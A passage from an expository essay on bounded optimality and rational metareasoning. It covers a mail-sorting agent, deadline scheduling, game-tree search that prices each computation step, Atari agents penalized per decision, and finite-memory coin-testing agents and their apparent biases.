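Both the best sequence and the best single network scored highest per second at around 6 letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% more. When letters came slowly, the sequence gained by rejecting fewer of them, because a short network had usually finished even if the next letter came early. When letters came every few seconds, a few short networks were more useful than one long one. The 90% rule did poorly when letters came fast, but caught up with the best single network once the mean gap was above about 4 seconds. The 50% rule matched the best single network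 for gaps of up to 2 seconds, but was far worse for gaps above 5.

The figure of 6 letters a minute depends on the accuracy curve and on how the score weights accuracy, rejections and speed. The 7% gain also needs some caution. Russell and Subramanian say it requires no extra computational resources, which is true of computing time. But the model doesn't count memory use, and a sequence has to store several networks where the chip stored one. The study also assumed the accuracy curve and didn't measure it on real letters.

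In another test, the average gap stayed at 20 seconds but individual gaps varied more and more. The best sequence's score hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

A simplified version of this test, in which a rejected letter scores nothing, shows why. If every gap is exactly 20 seconds, one long network is right nearly every time, and running a sequence of networks does no better. If the gap can be anything between 0 and 40 seconds, the best single network takes 4 seconds and scores about 0.88, while running networks of 1, 3, 5 and 8 seconds in turn scores about 0.93. The 1-second network answers in time for most of the letters with short gaps and the longer ones improve the answer for the rest, whereas a single network has to trade speed against accuracy.

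### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a different program may become the best if the machine gets a little more memory or runs one instruction faster. Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they compared algorithms for tasks such as sorting a list. They usually ignore constant factors and compare only how the running time grows as the list gets longer. An algorithm that takes twice as long as another on every list counts as equally good, while one whose running time grows faster counts as worse.

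Russell and Subramanian carried this idea over to agents and called the result asymptotic bounded optimality. Let n measure how complex an environment is, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Let kM be the same machine made k times faster. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

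V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n above n₀

Once environments are complex enough, the program running on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any rival on the original machine. The same k must work for every rival and every such environment. A similar definition allows k times more memory instead of more speed, and another compares average scores instead of worst-case scores.

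The definition makes the machine k times faster instead of giving the program k times longer to run. The two are equivalent for sorting a list, but an agent's program controls how long it computes, and more time may change what it does. Russell and Subramanian show that for ordinary problems, where a correct answer is worth more the sooner it comes, the asymptotically bounded-optimal programs are exactly the ones computer scientists already call optimal.

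The size of k matters because the definition allows any fixed number. In the version with average scores, even the chess program that searches to the end of the game could qualify, with a k of 10⁵⁰. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met the definition in a nontrivial environment, unless k were enormous.

### One program for every deadline

The best sequence for the sorter depends on how often letters arrive, so a change in that rate could require a new program. A designer with a faster machine can avoid this by using a method from earlier work by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, the best for 2 seconds, and so on for 4, 8 and longer, and runs them in that order until time is up.

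With the original quick, medium and slow procedures, the program for a 1-second deadline does nothing, because even quick takes 2 seconds. The programs for 2 and 4 seconds both run quick, and the program for 8 seconds runs slow. The combined program therefore runs quick, quick and then slow. On a machine four times faster, it first finishes quick after 0.5 seconds and finishes slow after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, running quick and then medium reaches a quality of 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds. The combined program on the faster machine does at least as well as this sequence at every deadline.

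The speed-up of four makes up for two kinds of wasted time. By the time a run finishes, the machine has spent almost as long on all the earlier, shorter runs. If the deadline falls just before the next run finishes, the machine has also spent almost twice as long as the last completed run on one that produces nothing. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the last run finishes at 15 seconds. A deadline just before that leaves the machine with the result of a 4-second run after almost 15 seconds of computing, a ratio of almost 3.75. As the runs get longer, this ratio approaches four. If the component programs are only asymptotically bounded-optimal and need speed-ups of their own, the total speed-up is four times the largest of these.

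No schedule of run times can guarantee a ratio smaller than four, as Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under very mild assumptions, only schedules that double each time guarantee a ratio of four. The designer can still use a forecast of the deadline to choose where the doubling starts.

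Suppose the forecast is 14 seconds. The machine can do a series of short runs, then one of 3.5 seconds, then one of 7 seconds that finishes just as time runs out. The ratio is then 14 to 7, or two. But if the deadline comes at 13.9 seconds, the longest finished run is 3.5 seconds, and the ratio is back to almost four. A forecast that gives probabilities for different deadlines is less sensitive to small errors. If the probabilities are right, Angelopoulos and colleagues can always bring the ratio of the average deadline to the average longest finished run down to about 2.77, while keeping the guarantee of four if the forecast is wrong. They also prove that no lower ratio can be achieved for every forecast while keeping that guarantee.

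These ratios measure computing time, and how much losing time reduces the quality of the answer depends on the task. On the simulated accuracy curve, cutting a sorter's time from 8 seconds to 2 lowers its accuracy from 99.9% to 83%, while a sorter cut from 20 seconds to 5 still reaches 99%.

The combined program also needs a rule for when to stop. When the deadline is uncertain, the signal is enough. If each second of delay instead lowers utility, there is no signal, so the designer has to supply an aspiration level, the answer quality at which the program stops. Russell and Subramanian set this level to the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach. Their construction therefore includes a satisficing rule, but the designer must work out its level separately for each rate.

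A designer who knows how likely each deadline is can make better use of the faster machine. If the deadline is uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, the combined program scores about 0.55 on that machine, while *slow* alone scores about 0.58. The combined program scores slightly lower because it runs *quick* twice, but it works with any deadline. In simulations, the combined program on the faster machine sorted letters faster and more accurately than the best sequence did on the original machine, at every arrival rate Russell and Subramanian tried.

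### Das's objections

In *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, the computer scientist Das (2006) agrees that bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents and recommends it to economists as a model of how people and firms decide. But he objects that the definition doesn't specify which problems an agent should expect, and that even when the designer knows which ones to expect, finding the best program is usually intractable.

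Which program is bounded-optimal for the sorter depends on the deadlines the designer expects. Suppose quick takes 1 second, and the designer expects a deadline anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. The bounded-optimal program is then quick followed by medium. But if letters actually arrive every 9 seconds, this program scores 0.5, while slow alone would score 0.7.

The doubling method answers this part of the objection, because the combined program works with any deadline if the machine is fast enough. But it still assumes that the designer knows how accurate each network is. Russell and Subramanian deal with that in a theorem about learning. For each possible run time, a learning algorithm looks at example letters and produces one procedure, with an estimate of its quality. The algorithm doesn't need to assume that any procedure of that length can read every letter. It only has to come close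 to the best one that exists. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best for its run time, and each estimate is within e of the true quality, then the sequence built from them satisfies

value of the best program − value of the learned program ≤ ε + 2e

The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the sequence they choose and underrate a better one. If the learned procedures are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates are within 0.01, the program loses at most 0.04.

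This bound can fail, since the examples may be unrepresentative. It holds with a probability greater than 1 − m(δ + d), where m is the number of procedures in the best sequence, δ is the chance that a given procedure misses its target, and d is the chance that a given estimate does. With five procedures and a 1% chance of each kind of failure, the probability is more than 90%. The number of examples needed grows only moderately as the targets get stricter.

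So the designer can replace some guesses about the mail with samples of it. But the samples must come from the same source as the letters the machine will sort later. If the post office moves the machine to a city where people write addresses differently, the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that the run times and the odds of the deadline are known, and that the learning happens outside the agent, before it starts work. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent that learns while it works may change which situations it meets next, and that little was known about learning in that case. They also thought that an agent with too small a program might never settle on one best design, and would have to keep rewriting itself as conditions changed.

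Das's example of this harder kind of learning is Mary, who has to make 100 yes-or-no predictions from numerical data and finds out after each one whether she was right. In principle she could start with a probability for every possible pattern and update all of them after each answer, but this takes far too much computation. She could instead use one of several standard learning algorithms, but none is clearly the best across different kinds of data. Even if she knew exactly how much time and memory she had, she couldn't work out from that which one to choose.

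The question is harder for an agent with many tasks. Its time and memory have to cover all of them, so the best program overall may be worse at each task than a program built for that task alone. Das suggests that some apparent human errors could come from a brain that saves effort on one problem for use on others. Russell says many people now explain human mistakes this way, but adds that the explanation works if you make enough assumptions. A researcher who can choose the tasks and limits after seeing the mistakes can make many of them look optimal.

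Dynamic programming finds the best sequence for the sorter quickly, so the objection that the design problem is intractable doesn't apply here. The problem is tractable because the set of programs is so restricted. A program can only run procedures in a fixed order and use the answer of the best one. It can't stop early when a zip code is easy to read, or combine the answers of two networks that disagree. The problem can still become hard. Russell and Subramanian mention a result by John Binder that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries if it can find out about the deadline only by querying its probability at one time after another.

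The asymptotic version helps by accepting programs that are best up to a constant factor, but a designer still has to show that no rival beats the program by more than that factor. For an ordinary problem, this means proving that no algorithm has a slower-growing running time, and computer scientists have such proofs for only some problems. The asymptotic version helps even less with chess, because its worst-case definition applies only to environments above some level of complexity, n₀. Ordinary chess never gets more complex than an 8-by-8 board allows, so every chess program meets the definition trivially if n₀ is set high enough.

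Das concludes that designers often have to do without proof. They should use the best program found so far and test it on problems as close as possible to the real ones the agent will meet. For an agent that manages someone's money, he would ask which program we would trust with our own finances. Economists could then use the same program as a model of an investor.

Designers can follow this advice today, but it makes the standard depend on what people have already tried. As long as every known sorter used a single network, the best of them would too. Testing it on real mail could show how many letters it misread, but not that running several networks in sequence would do better.

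## Game-playing agents that choose when to compute

The mail sorter runs its networks in a fixed order, even when a zip code is easy to read. A chess player who gave every move the same amount of thought would waste time on obvious moves and rush the difficult ones. Russell and Subramanian quote the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Classical, or type I, rationality ignores those costs.

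Leonard Savage, another statistician, had pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply fully with the classical theory, because its value follows from things they already know. This is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. In a draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

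### The value of one more step

In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald began to treat each step of a computation as an action with a value of its own. Suppose a program currently favours action α, and after computing step S it would favour action α′. As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises their definition, the value of the step is

value of S = U(α′) − U(α) − cost of the time that S takes

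The result of a computation step is unknown until the program runs it, so the program chooses steps by their expected value. It keeps running the step with the highest expected value until no step has a positive expected value, and then it acts. This is a form of metareasoning, which is computation that decides what to compute and when to stop.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes a case small enough to work through by hand. A program has to choose between two moves. It is told that the first move wins half the time. It has no information about the second, so it treats every win rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before choosing, it can simulate games that start with the second move. Suppose a win adds 1 to the program's score and each simulation subtracts 0.05.

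The first simulated game is equally likely to be a win or a loss. After a win, the program's estimate for the second move rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so it switches to that move. After a loss, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the program stays with the first move, which is worth 1/2. The expected improvement is

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/12, or about 0.083

This is more than the cost of 0.05, so the simulation has a value of about 0.033.

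Suppose the program wins that game and considers simulating another. A second win would raise the estimate to 3/4, and the program would still choose the second move. A loss would bring the estimate back to 1/2, the same as the first move, so switching back would gain nothing. The second simulation therefore can't improve the choice, and its value is −0.05. The same holds if the program lost the first game, so it should stop after one simulation.

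Russell and Wefald calculate the expected benefit of a search step that examines an alternative to the current best move in the same way as the house seller calculates the benefit of one more offer. It is the average amount by which the alternative's new estimate will exceed the current best move's value, counting zero when it doesn't.

A program that looks only one step ahead can stop too early, because it may take several simulations to change its choice. Suppose each simulation reduces utility by 0.005 instead of 0.05. The second simulation still has no benefit by itself, but the second and third together have an expected benefit of about 0.017, since two results in a row against the current choice would reverse it. The one-step rule misses this gain, even though the two simulations reduce utility by only 0.01. At 0.05 per simulation, the rule makes no mistake, because from the second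 simulation onward the benefit never exceeds the reduction, however many steps ahead the program looks.

Hay and colleagues prove that the utility the best policy gives up to computation is, on average, no greater than the value of perfect information. A single decision can exceed that limit. Suppose the second of two moves is equally likely to have a win rate of one-third or two-thirds, and each simulation takes little computation. If the simulated games keep alternating between wins and losses, the evidence stays balanced and one more simulation is worth as much as it was at the start, so the program should continue however much computation it has already used.

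Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested the approach on the board game Othello. Their program played against one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that can't affect the choice. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, but Russell and Wefald's won soundly while examining far fewer of them.

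*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) describes a later version that decides about one position at a time instead of a whole set of replies. Russell adjusted the program's penalty for time spent until it played at least as well as alpha-beta. Against alpha-beta searching two moves deep, each program won eight games, and Russell's examined 9,280 positions while alpha-beta examined 44,866. Against alpha-beta searching six moves deep, Russell's program won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323, about 60 times as many.

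Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but the difference in the number of positions is large. However, that count leaves out the time the program spends estimating the value of each step. Russell's formula for that value contains an integral that is hard to compute during a game, so the program uses approximations and tables he prepared beforehand.

### Deciding how long to decide

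The program with two moves has the same difficulty. To follow the rule, it must calculate that the first simulation would improve its choice by 0.083, and this calculation also takes time. If the time penalty for the calculation is 0.01, the program still does better than if it had moved immediately. If the penalty is 0.04, it exceeds the simulation's net gain of 0.033, and the program would have done better to play the first move immediately. It could first calculate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that would take time too, and so on without end.

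Lin notes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life people do stop the regress at some level. The problem is to explain why stopping there is rational.

Economic theorists often model a limited agent by assuming that it picks the best decision procedure for its situation, which seems to bring back perfect rationality one level up. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, continues this regress of choosing how to choose past every finite level and shows that the result is a model of everything the agent perceives as an option, including every way to refine its perceptions. In that model, the agent must choose the option it perceives as best. A theorist can therefore assume optimal choice by a limited agent without contradiction, but this doesn't help a game-playing program that has to move within a second.

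A practical approach is to fix a game-playing program's stopping policy in advance. The designer can solve the two-move example once and write the answer into the program: simulate one game, then play the second move after a win and the first move after a loss. This program averages 0.533 after a deduction for the simulation, compared with 0.5 for playing immediately, and it never calculates how long to think. Russell and Subramanian argue that only this kind of approach works. If Good's standard is applied to each decision separately, an agent could hardly justify anything less than the best sequence of steps, and finding that sequence is often harder than solving the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty by comparing whole programs.

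The designer still has to compute the best policy, but only once. For a choice between a known and an unknown move, Hay and colleagues show that the time this takes grows with the inverse square of the penalty for each simulation, so halving the penalty makes the computation take about four times as long. If the design work counts as a loss of ten wins, a gain of 0.033 wins per decision makes up for it after about 300 decisions.

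A fixed policy ends the regress for the agent but moves it to the designer, who has to decide how long to look for a better policy. This does less harm because the effort of the search is spread over many decisions, but in principle the designer has no better way to decide when to stop than the agent had. In practice, designers probably stop when a policy seems good enough, much like Simon's house seller with an aspiration level.

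The program also depends on its designer's assumptions. If the penalty for a simulation rose to 0.1, it would still simulate one game per decision and do 0.017 worse each time than a program that played immediately. A designer could supply several policies for different conditions, but then something has to choose among them. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, made this point about human thinking. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Todd and their research group had argued that optimising under constraints leads to a regress over how much information to consider. Feeney replied that in some cases their own simple rules lead to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide.

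An agent can also learn from experience when to compute, so its designer doesn't have to work this out. The designer still has to choose a learning method and decide how much to penalize the agent for computing.

### Atari players that pay for each decision

Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, used Atari video games to test agents that choose when to compute. They started from Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The games run at 60 frames per second, and DQN chooses an action every five frames, so it makes 12 decisions per second whatever is happening on the screen.

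Their modified version, Compute DQN, chooses an action together with how long to repeat it: 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. Until that time is up, it does no further processing. It can therefore make anything from 12 decisions per second down to 1.5. Each decision costs a fixed amount c, which Orenstein and colleagues subtract from the game reward, and repeating an action is free. The agent learns to estimate the value of each combination of action and duration as

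reward while repeating the action − c + discounted value of the best next choice

A longer duration saves future charges, but the agent can't react to anything new until it ends.

Orenstein and colleagues set a separate penalty per decision, c, for each game, measured in game points. They divided the reward that a fully trained DQN collects by the number of decisions it makes. If DQN collected a reward of 300 in 3,000 decisions, for example, c would be 0.1, and DQN's net score would be zero. An agent that collected 300 in 1,000 decisions would have a net score of 200.

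This penalty for computing is a convenient choice for an experiment, and Orenstein and colleagues expect real applications to supply a more natural one. In their example of a solar panel that turns to follow the sun, the agent's computing uses electricity that the panel could otherwise export. The reward and the penalty are then both amounts of energy, so no conversion rate between them is needed.

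The comparison covered 46 games, with ten training runs for each. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions. Compute DQN ended up making 3.6 decisions per second on average, compared with DQN's 12. It scored higher than DQN on 75% of the games. The largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and the largest loss was 30%, on Demon Attack. The geometric mean score, with a human player's score as 100%, was 233% for Compute DQN and 189% for DQN.

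Compute DQN's better play is surprising, because it was penalized for computing. One possible reason is that it saw more of each game. In 40 million decisions, DQN sees 200 million frames, while Compute DQN saw between 262 million (in Double Dunk) and 1.34 billion (in Freeway). Orenstein and colleagues reply that the games with the lowest decision rates were not the ones with the largest improvements. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since extra practice may help much more in some games than in others. Extra play is also easy to provide in simulated Atari, whereas a robot that learned in the same way would need more hours of real movement.

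Another possible reason is that a slower rate is better for learning. To test this, Orenstein and colleagues trained DQN at a fixed 4 decisions per second, close to the average rate that Compute DQN had learned. This agent averaged 202% of the human score on 44 games, against 225% for Compute DQN on the same games. Compute DQN did better on 61% of them, but much worse on Centipede. Being able to vary the rate therefore seems to explain more of the improvement than the lower rate does, although the averages for 44 and 46 games aren't strictly comparable. They also gave the same choice of durations to Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN. This version's rate fell to about 2 decisions per second, and it beat ordinary Rainbow on only 57% of the games.

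The two slow agents differ in what they can do. DQN at 4 decisions per second cannot implement any agent function that changes its action within 15 frames. Compute DQN can always pick the shortest duration, so it can still play exactly as ordinary DQN does. The compute penalty discourages frequent decisions without shrinking its feasible set.

The agent learned to use this freedom differently in each game. In Pong, it made more decisions just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer while the ball travelled towards the opponent. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it made more decisions when the ball sped up or the paddle shrank, and fewer when the ball was trapped behind the wall.

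The order in which the agent learned to play well and to make fewer decisions also varied by game. In Pong, it learned to play well first. In Breakout, it halved its decision rate within the first million decisions, when it could hardly score and most decisions used computation for little benefit. The rate rose again once well-timed moves began to earn points.

Orenstein and colleagues also varied the penalty from a tenth of c to ten times c in shorter runs on Pong, Breakout and Asterix. The agents made fewer decisions as the penalty rose. A high penalty reduced the score in Breakout and Asterix but hardly affected it in Pong.

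These agents avoid the regress during play because the network estimates the value of every duration at the same time as the value of every action, so choosing a duration takes no separate step. The agents learned when to compute over 40 million training decisions, the same number that ordinary DQN used. The designers fixed the rest, including the penalty for computing, the four durations, the learning method and the amount of computation per decision. An agent can therefore skip a decision, but it can't adjust how much it computes for a decision to the difficulty of the position. Orenstein and colleagues suggest that future agents might choose between a smaller and a larger network.

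### A charge for each bit

Compute DQN pays the same for a decision that changes its action as for one that confirms it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, base the charge on how much the decision changes. Their agent starts with a default, p₀(x), which is the probability that it would choose action x without deliberating. Deliberation turns this into a new probability, p(x). The agent should choose p to maximise

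Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and 1/β is the price of moving. The best choice has a simple form:

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is very large, deliberation is almost free and the agent nearly always takes the best action. When β is close to 0, the agent sticks to its default.

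Suppose there are two actions with payoffs of 1 and 0, the agent's default is to pick either with equal probability, and β is 1. The agent then chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Moving from 0.5 to 0.73 takes about 0.16 bits of information. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, at β = 1 it subtracts about 0.69 from the expected payoff for each bit, which comes to 0.11 here. The net payoff is 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Always taking the better action would use a full bit and leave a net payoff of only 0.31, less than the 0.5 the agent gets without deliberating.

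| β | Chance of the better action | Bits used | Charge | Payoff after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities. The amount depends only on the probability of what remains, rises as that probability falls, and adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. Because the amounts add up, for example, narrowing four equally likely actions to one must take the same amount as halving them twice, which is two bits.

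They also interpret the penalty per bit as physical work. Confining a single gas molecule to half of its box fixes one bit and takes a minimum amount of work, which depends on the temperature. Setting a coin to heads or a door to open also fixes one bit but takes more work, so the work per bit depends on the device.

For some kinds of computing, the number of bits is a good guide to the time needed. An agent searching for one entry in a sorted list of 1,024 can halve the list at each step and finish in ten steps, and selecting one entry from 1,024 also takes ten bits. The formula also makes the agent deliberate less when the payoffs are closer together. If the two payoffs differ by 0.1 instead of 1, with β still at 1, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.52 and uses 0.002 bits.

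But the number of bits depends only on the probabilities before and after, not on the work needed to change them. An agent that thinks for an hour without changing its probabilities has used zero bits. If the list is unsorted and the agent has to check entries one by one, it needs about 512 checks on average, but the choice still uses ten bits. In Savage's bet, going from an even guess among ten digits to the right one uses about 3.3 bits for both the hundredth digit of π and the billionth, although the billionth takes far more computation to find.

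Ortega and Braun intend the charge to represent the work of evaluating payoffs. But an agent can calculate p from their formula only if it already knows the payoff of every action, and in Othello most of the work is finding those payoffs. The formula therefore describes how an agent would behave if it balanced payoff against bits perfectly, but it doesn't give the agent a way to find that balance. The charge per decision in the Atari experiments is cruder, but it follows computing time closely because DQN's network does the same amount of work for each decision, whether or not the action changes.

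## A coin tester and a game player with a few states of memory

In Ortega and Braun's model, every bit an agent uses in a decision reduces its net utility. A memory limit can also be measured in bits, but it is a fixed cap. An agent with three bits of memory has at most eight states, and it can't get a ninth by giving up utility.

The standard model of such an agent is the finite-state machine, whose only memory is its current state, one of a fixed number. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) defines it by two rules. One gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation, and the other gives the output for each state. The word "machine" here means the complete agent, including its program as well as its hardware.

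Suppose the corridor robot has two states, A and B. It starts in A, where it goes left. The first dark reading switches it to B, where it stays and goes right. A thousand steps later, its moves still depend on that one reading. A rule that used only the latest reading couldn't do this. But the robot can't tell whether it has had one dark reading or fifty. A third state would let it distinguish one from two or more, and each further state would let it count one higher.

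If a light reading instead takes the robot back to A, its state records only the latest reading. With two states, two readings and two moves, there are 64 possible sets of rules, however long the robot runs. With full memory, the number of possible agent functions grows with every step.

### Telling two coins apart

An agent is given a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, both equally likely. The agent watches an unlimited series of tosses and must always have a guess about which kind of coin it is. This is easy if the agent can count heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that the majority points to the wrong coin is less than one in a billion.

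An agent with two states can guess according to the latest toss. It is then wrong 40% of the time, after ten tosses or after a million. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how much better an agent with m states can do. Their formula uses a number γ, which measures how strongly a single observation can separate the two coins. Heads is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 times as likely. Dividing the largest of these ratios by the smallest gives γ = 2.25. When both coins are equally likely, the lowest long-run error is

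1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)) = 1 / (1 + 1.5^(m−1))

The lower bound on the probability of a wrong guess is 0.40 for two states, so no two-state rule does better than copying the latest toss. The bound falls to 0.165 for five states and 0.055 for eight states, or three bits. Each extra state multiplies the odds of a right guess by 1.5.

More tosses can't bring the error down to zero, because an agent that can change its guess will sometimes change it wrongly. Suppose five states stand in a line from "surely tails" to "surely heads", and each toss moves the agent one place. Four tails in a row take it from "surely heads" to "surely tails". The heads coin produces four tails in a row with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, so over unlimited tosses this happens repeatedly. If the designer made the end states permanent, the agent would keep its guess for ever after reaching one, but it could reach the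 wrong one early on.

Hellman and Cover's proof compares how much time the agent spends in each state with one coin and with the other. As Berg and colleagues explain, the ratio of these two times can grow by at most a factor of γ from one state to the next, since no single observation separates the coins by more than that. Over m states it can grow by at most γ^(m−1), and this limits the odds of guessing right:

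(odds of being right with the heads coin) × (odds of being right with the tails coin) ≤ γ^(m−1)

With five states, the product is at most 2.25⁴, or about 25.6. An agent that does equally well with both coins therefore has odds of at most about 5.06 to 1 of being right, which corresponds to the error of 0.165.

When one coin is much more common than the other, a small memory may be no use. If nine coins in ten are heads coins, an agent that ignores the tosses and always guesses heads is wrong 10% of the time. By Hellman and Cover's general formula, two or three states can't improve on this, and four states reduce the error only to 9.9%.

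### Why the best agent rarely leaves its end states

The obvious design is the row of states just described, where an agent at one end stays there until a toss points the other way. With three states and the heads coin, the agent spends 21% of its time at the tails end, 32% in the middle and 47% at the heads end. If it guesses at random in the middle, it is wrong 37% of the time, although an error of 31% is possible with three states.

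The loss comes from the middle state, where the agent does no better than chance. At the ends it is right 2.25 times as often as it is wrong. Hellman and Cover's agent therefore leaves an end state with only a small probability, such as 0.01, when a toss would otherwise move it out. This probability is the same at both ends, so the ratio of 2.25 doesn't change. But the middle state's share of the time falls from 32% to less than 0.5%, and the error falls to 0.309.

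A smaller leaving probability brings the error still closer to the limit of 0.308. But at exactly zero the error jumps to 0.40, because the agent never changes the guess it makes after its first toss. The table compares the three designs for agents that start in the middle state.

| States | Leaves an end at the first contrary toss | Never leaves an end | Leaves an end very rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
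| 3 | 0.368 | 0.400 | 0.308 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.308 | 0.165 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.038 |
| 15 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.003 |

So there is no best leaving probability. Lowering any small positive probability always improves it, as long as it stays above zero, and zero is worse than either. The argument that a best chess program exists doesn't apply here, because a probability can take infinitely many values. Hellman and Cover show that in general no agent reaches the limit, though some come as close to it as the designer likes.

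Coming closer takes more tosses. With a leaving probability of 0.01, a three-state agent at the wrong end stays there for an average of 167 tosses. The formula describes only the long run. After 100 tosses, an agent with this leaving probability still has an error of about 0.36, while one with a leaving probability of 0.1 has already reached 0.32.

The same design works when an observation can take more than two values, as with a die. According to *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the agent moves one way when it sees the value that most favours one hypothesis, moves the opposite way when it sees the value that most favours the other, and ignores all other values.

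### What randomness and a clock are worth

To leave an end state with probability 0.01, the agent needs a source of randomness besides the coin. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that, for any number of states, there are problems where a deterministic agent with that many states does hardly better than chance, while a randomised agent with two states is almost always right.

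For example, one coin might land tails once in 100 tosses and another once in 10,000. A randomised agent can switch its guess to "once in 100" whenever it sees tails, and switch back after each head with probability 0.001. It is wrong about 9% of the time with either coin. A deterministic agent with two states can't wait for hundreds of heads before it switches back. Both coins produce long runs of heads, so it spends nearly all its time in the same states with either coin.

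For any one pair of coins, though, the advantage of randomness is limited. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) showed that a deterministic agent can always make up for its lack of randomness with a fixed number of extra bits, however large its memory already is. Berg and colleagues describe a deterministic agent that changes its guess only after a long run of heads or of tails. For the coins with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, their formula implies that this agent needs about twice as many states as the randomised agent, or one extra bit of memory, to reach the same small error.

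A clock, which lets the agent's rules depend on the number of the toss, helps far more. Cover showed that the error can then approach zero with four states, and Koplowitz later showed that three are enough. Cover's agent tests alternately for runs of heads and runs of tails, and the required runs get longer over time. He chose their lengths so that the heads coin passes infinitely many heads tests but only finitely many tails tests. After some point, the agent therefore never switches to the wrong guess.

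Berg and colleagues leave out agents that use a clock, because a clock that runs forever needs unlimited memory of its own. An agent that used one would be relying on memory outside itself, like a note on a wall.

### Apparent biases

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, applied this kind of limit to human judgement. In her model, a decision-maker with a fixed number of memory states receives signals about which of two claims is true. After each signal, there is a small, constant chance that the signals end and the decision-maker must act on one of the claims.

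In a working paper with the same title, Wilson (2003) solved the case where each signal points to the true claim with probability ρ. When the signals are likely to go on for a long time, the chance of acting correctly with N memory states approaches

1 / (1 + ((1−ρ)/ρ)^(N−1))

With ρ = 0.6, this is the accuracy of the best coin tester. The best rule is also the same. Once the decision-maker is as convinced as the memory allows, they should ignore nearly all further signals.

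Over a short series of signals, someone who follows this rule looks biased. With three states and a start in the middle, the first signal decides their opinion, and they then disregard most of the evidence against it. Two people's opinions can even diverge after they see the same evidence. Suppose each person has four states, from 1 (surely false) to 4 (surely true), and the signals are false, true, true. A person who starts in state 2 moves to state 1 after the first signal and most likely stays there. A person who starts in state 3 moves to 2, back to 3 and then to 4. Both are now more certain of what they believed at the start. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies on whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced.

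The rule also produces too much confidence early and too little later. With ρ = 0.6 and three states, a person in an end state should be 69% sure, whatever signals brought them there. After a single signal, the evidence supports only 60% confidence. After 60 signals for the claim and 40 against it, the evidence supports more than 99.9%, but a person in the end state that favors the claim is still 69% sure.

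Wilson proves that the decision-maker has no reason to depart from this rule, even when it requires ignoring good evidence. Given what they can infer from their memory state, and given that they will follow the rule later, no single departure improves their chances. This result depends on the constant chance that the signals will stop. If the number of signals were fixed, the decision-maker could sometimes infer that few were left and would then do better to follow the evidence.

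The model shows that these habits can be part of the best rule for an agent with a small memory, but it is much weaker evidence about why people have them. The two readers move apart after three signals only because their opinions have four levels. If their opinions had 20 levels and started near the middle, both would move towards "true" and neither would come near an end state. An opinion on capital punishment could have only a few levels, but the experiment didn't measure how many.

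### Ten rounds with a known end

Unlike the coin, another player may respond to what an agent can remember. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns a player one more point than cooperating would, whatever the other player does.

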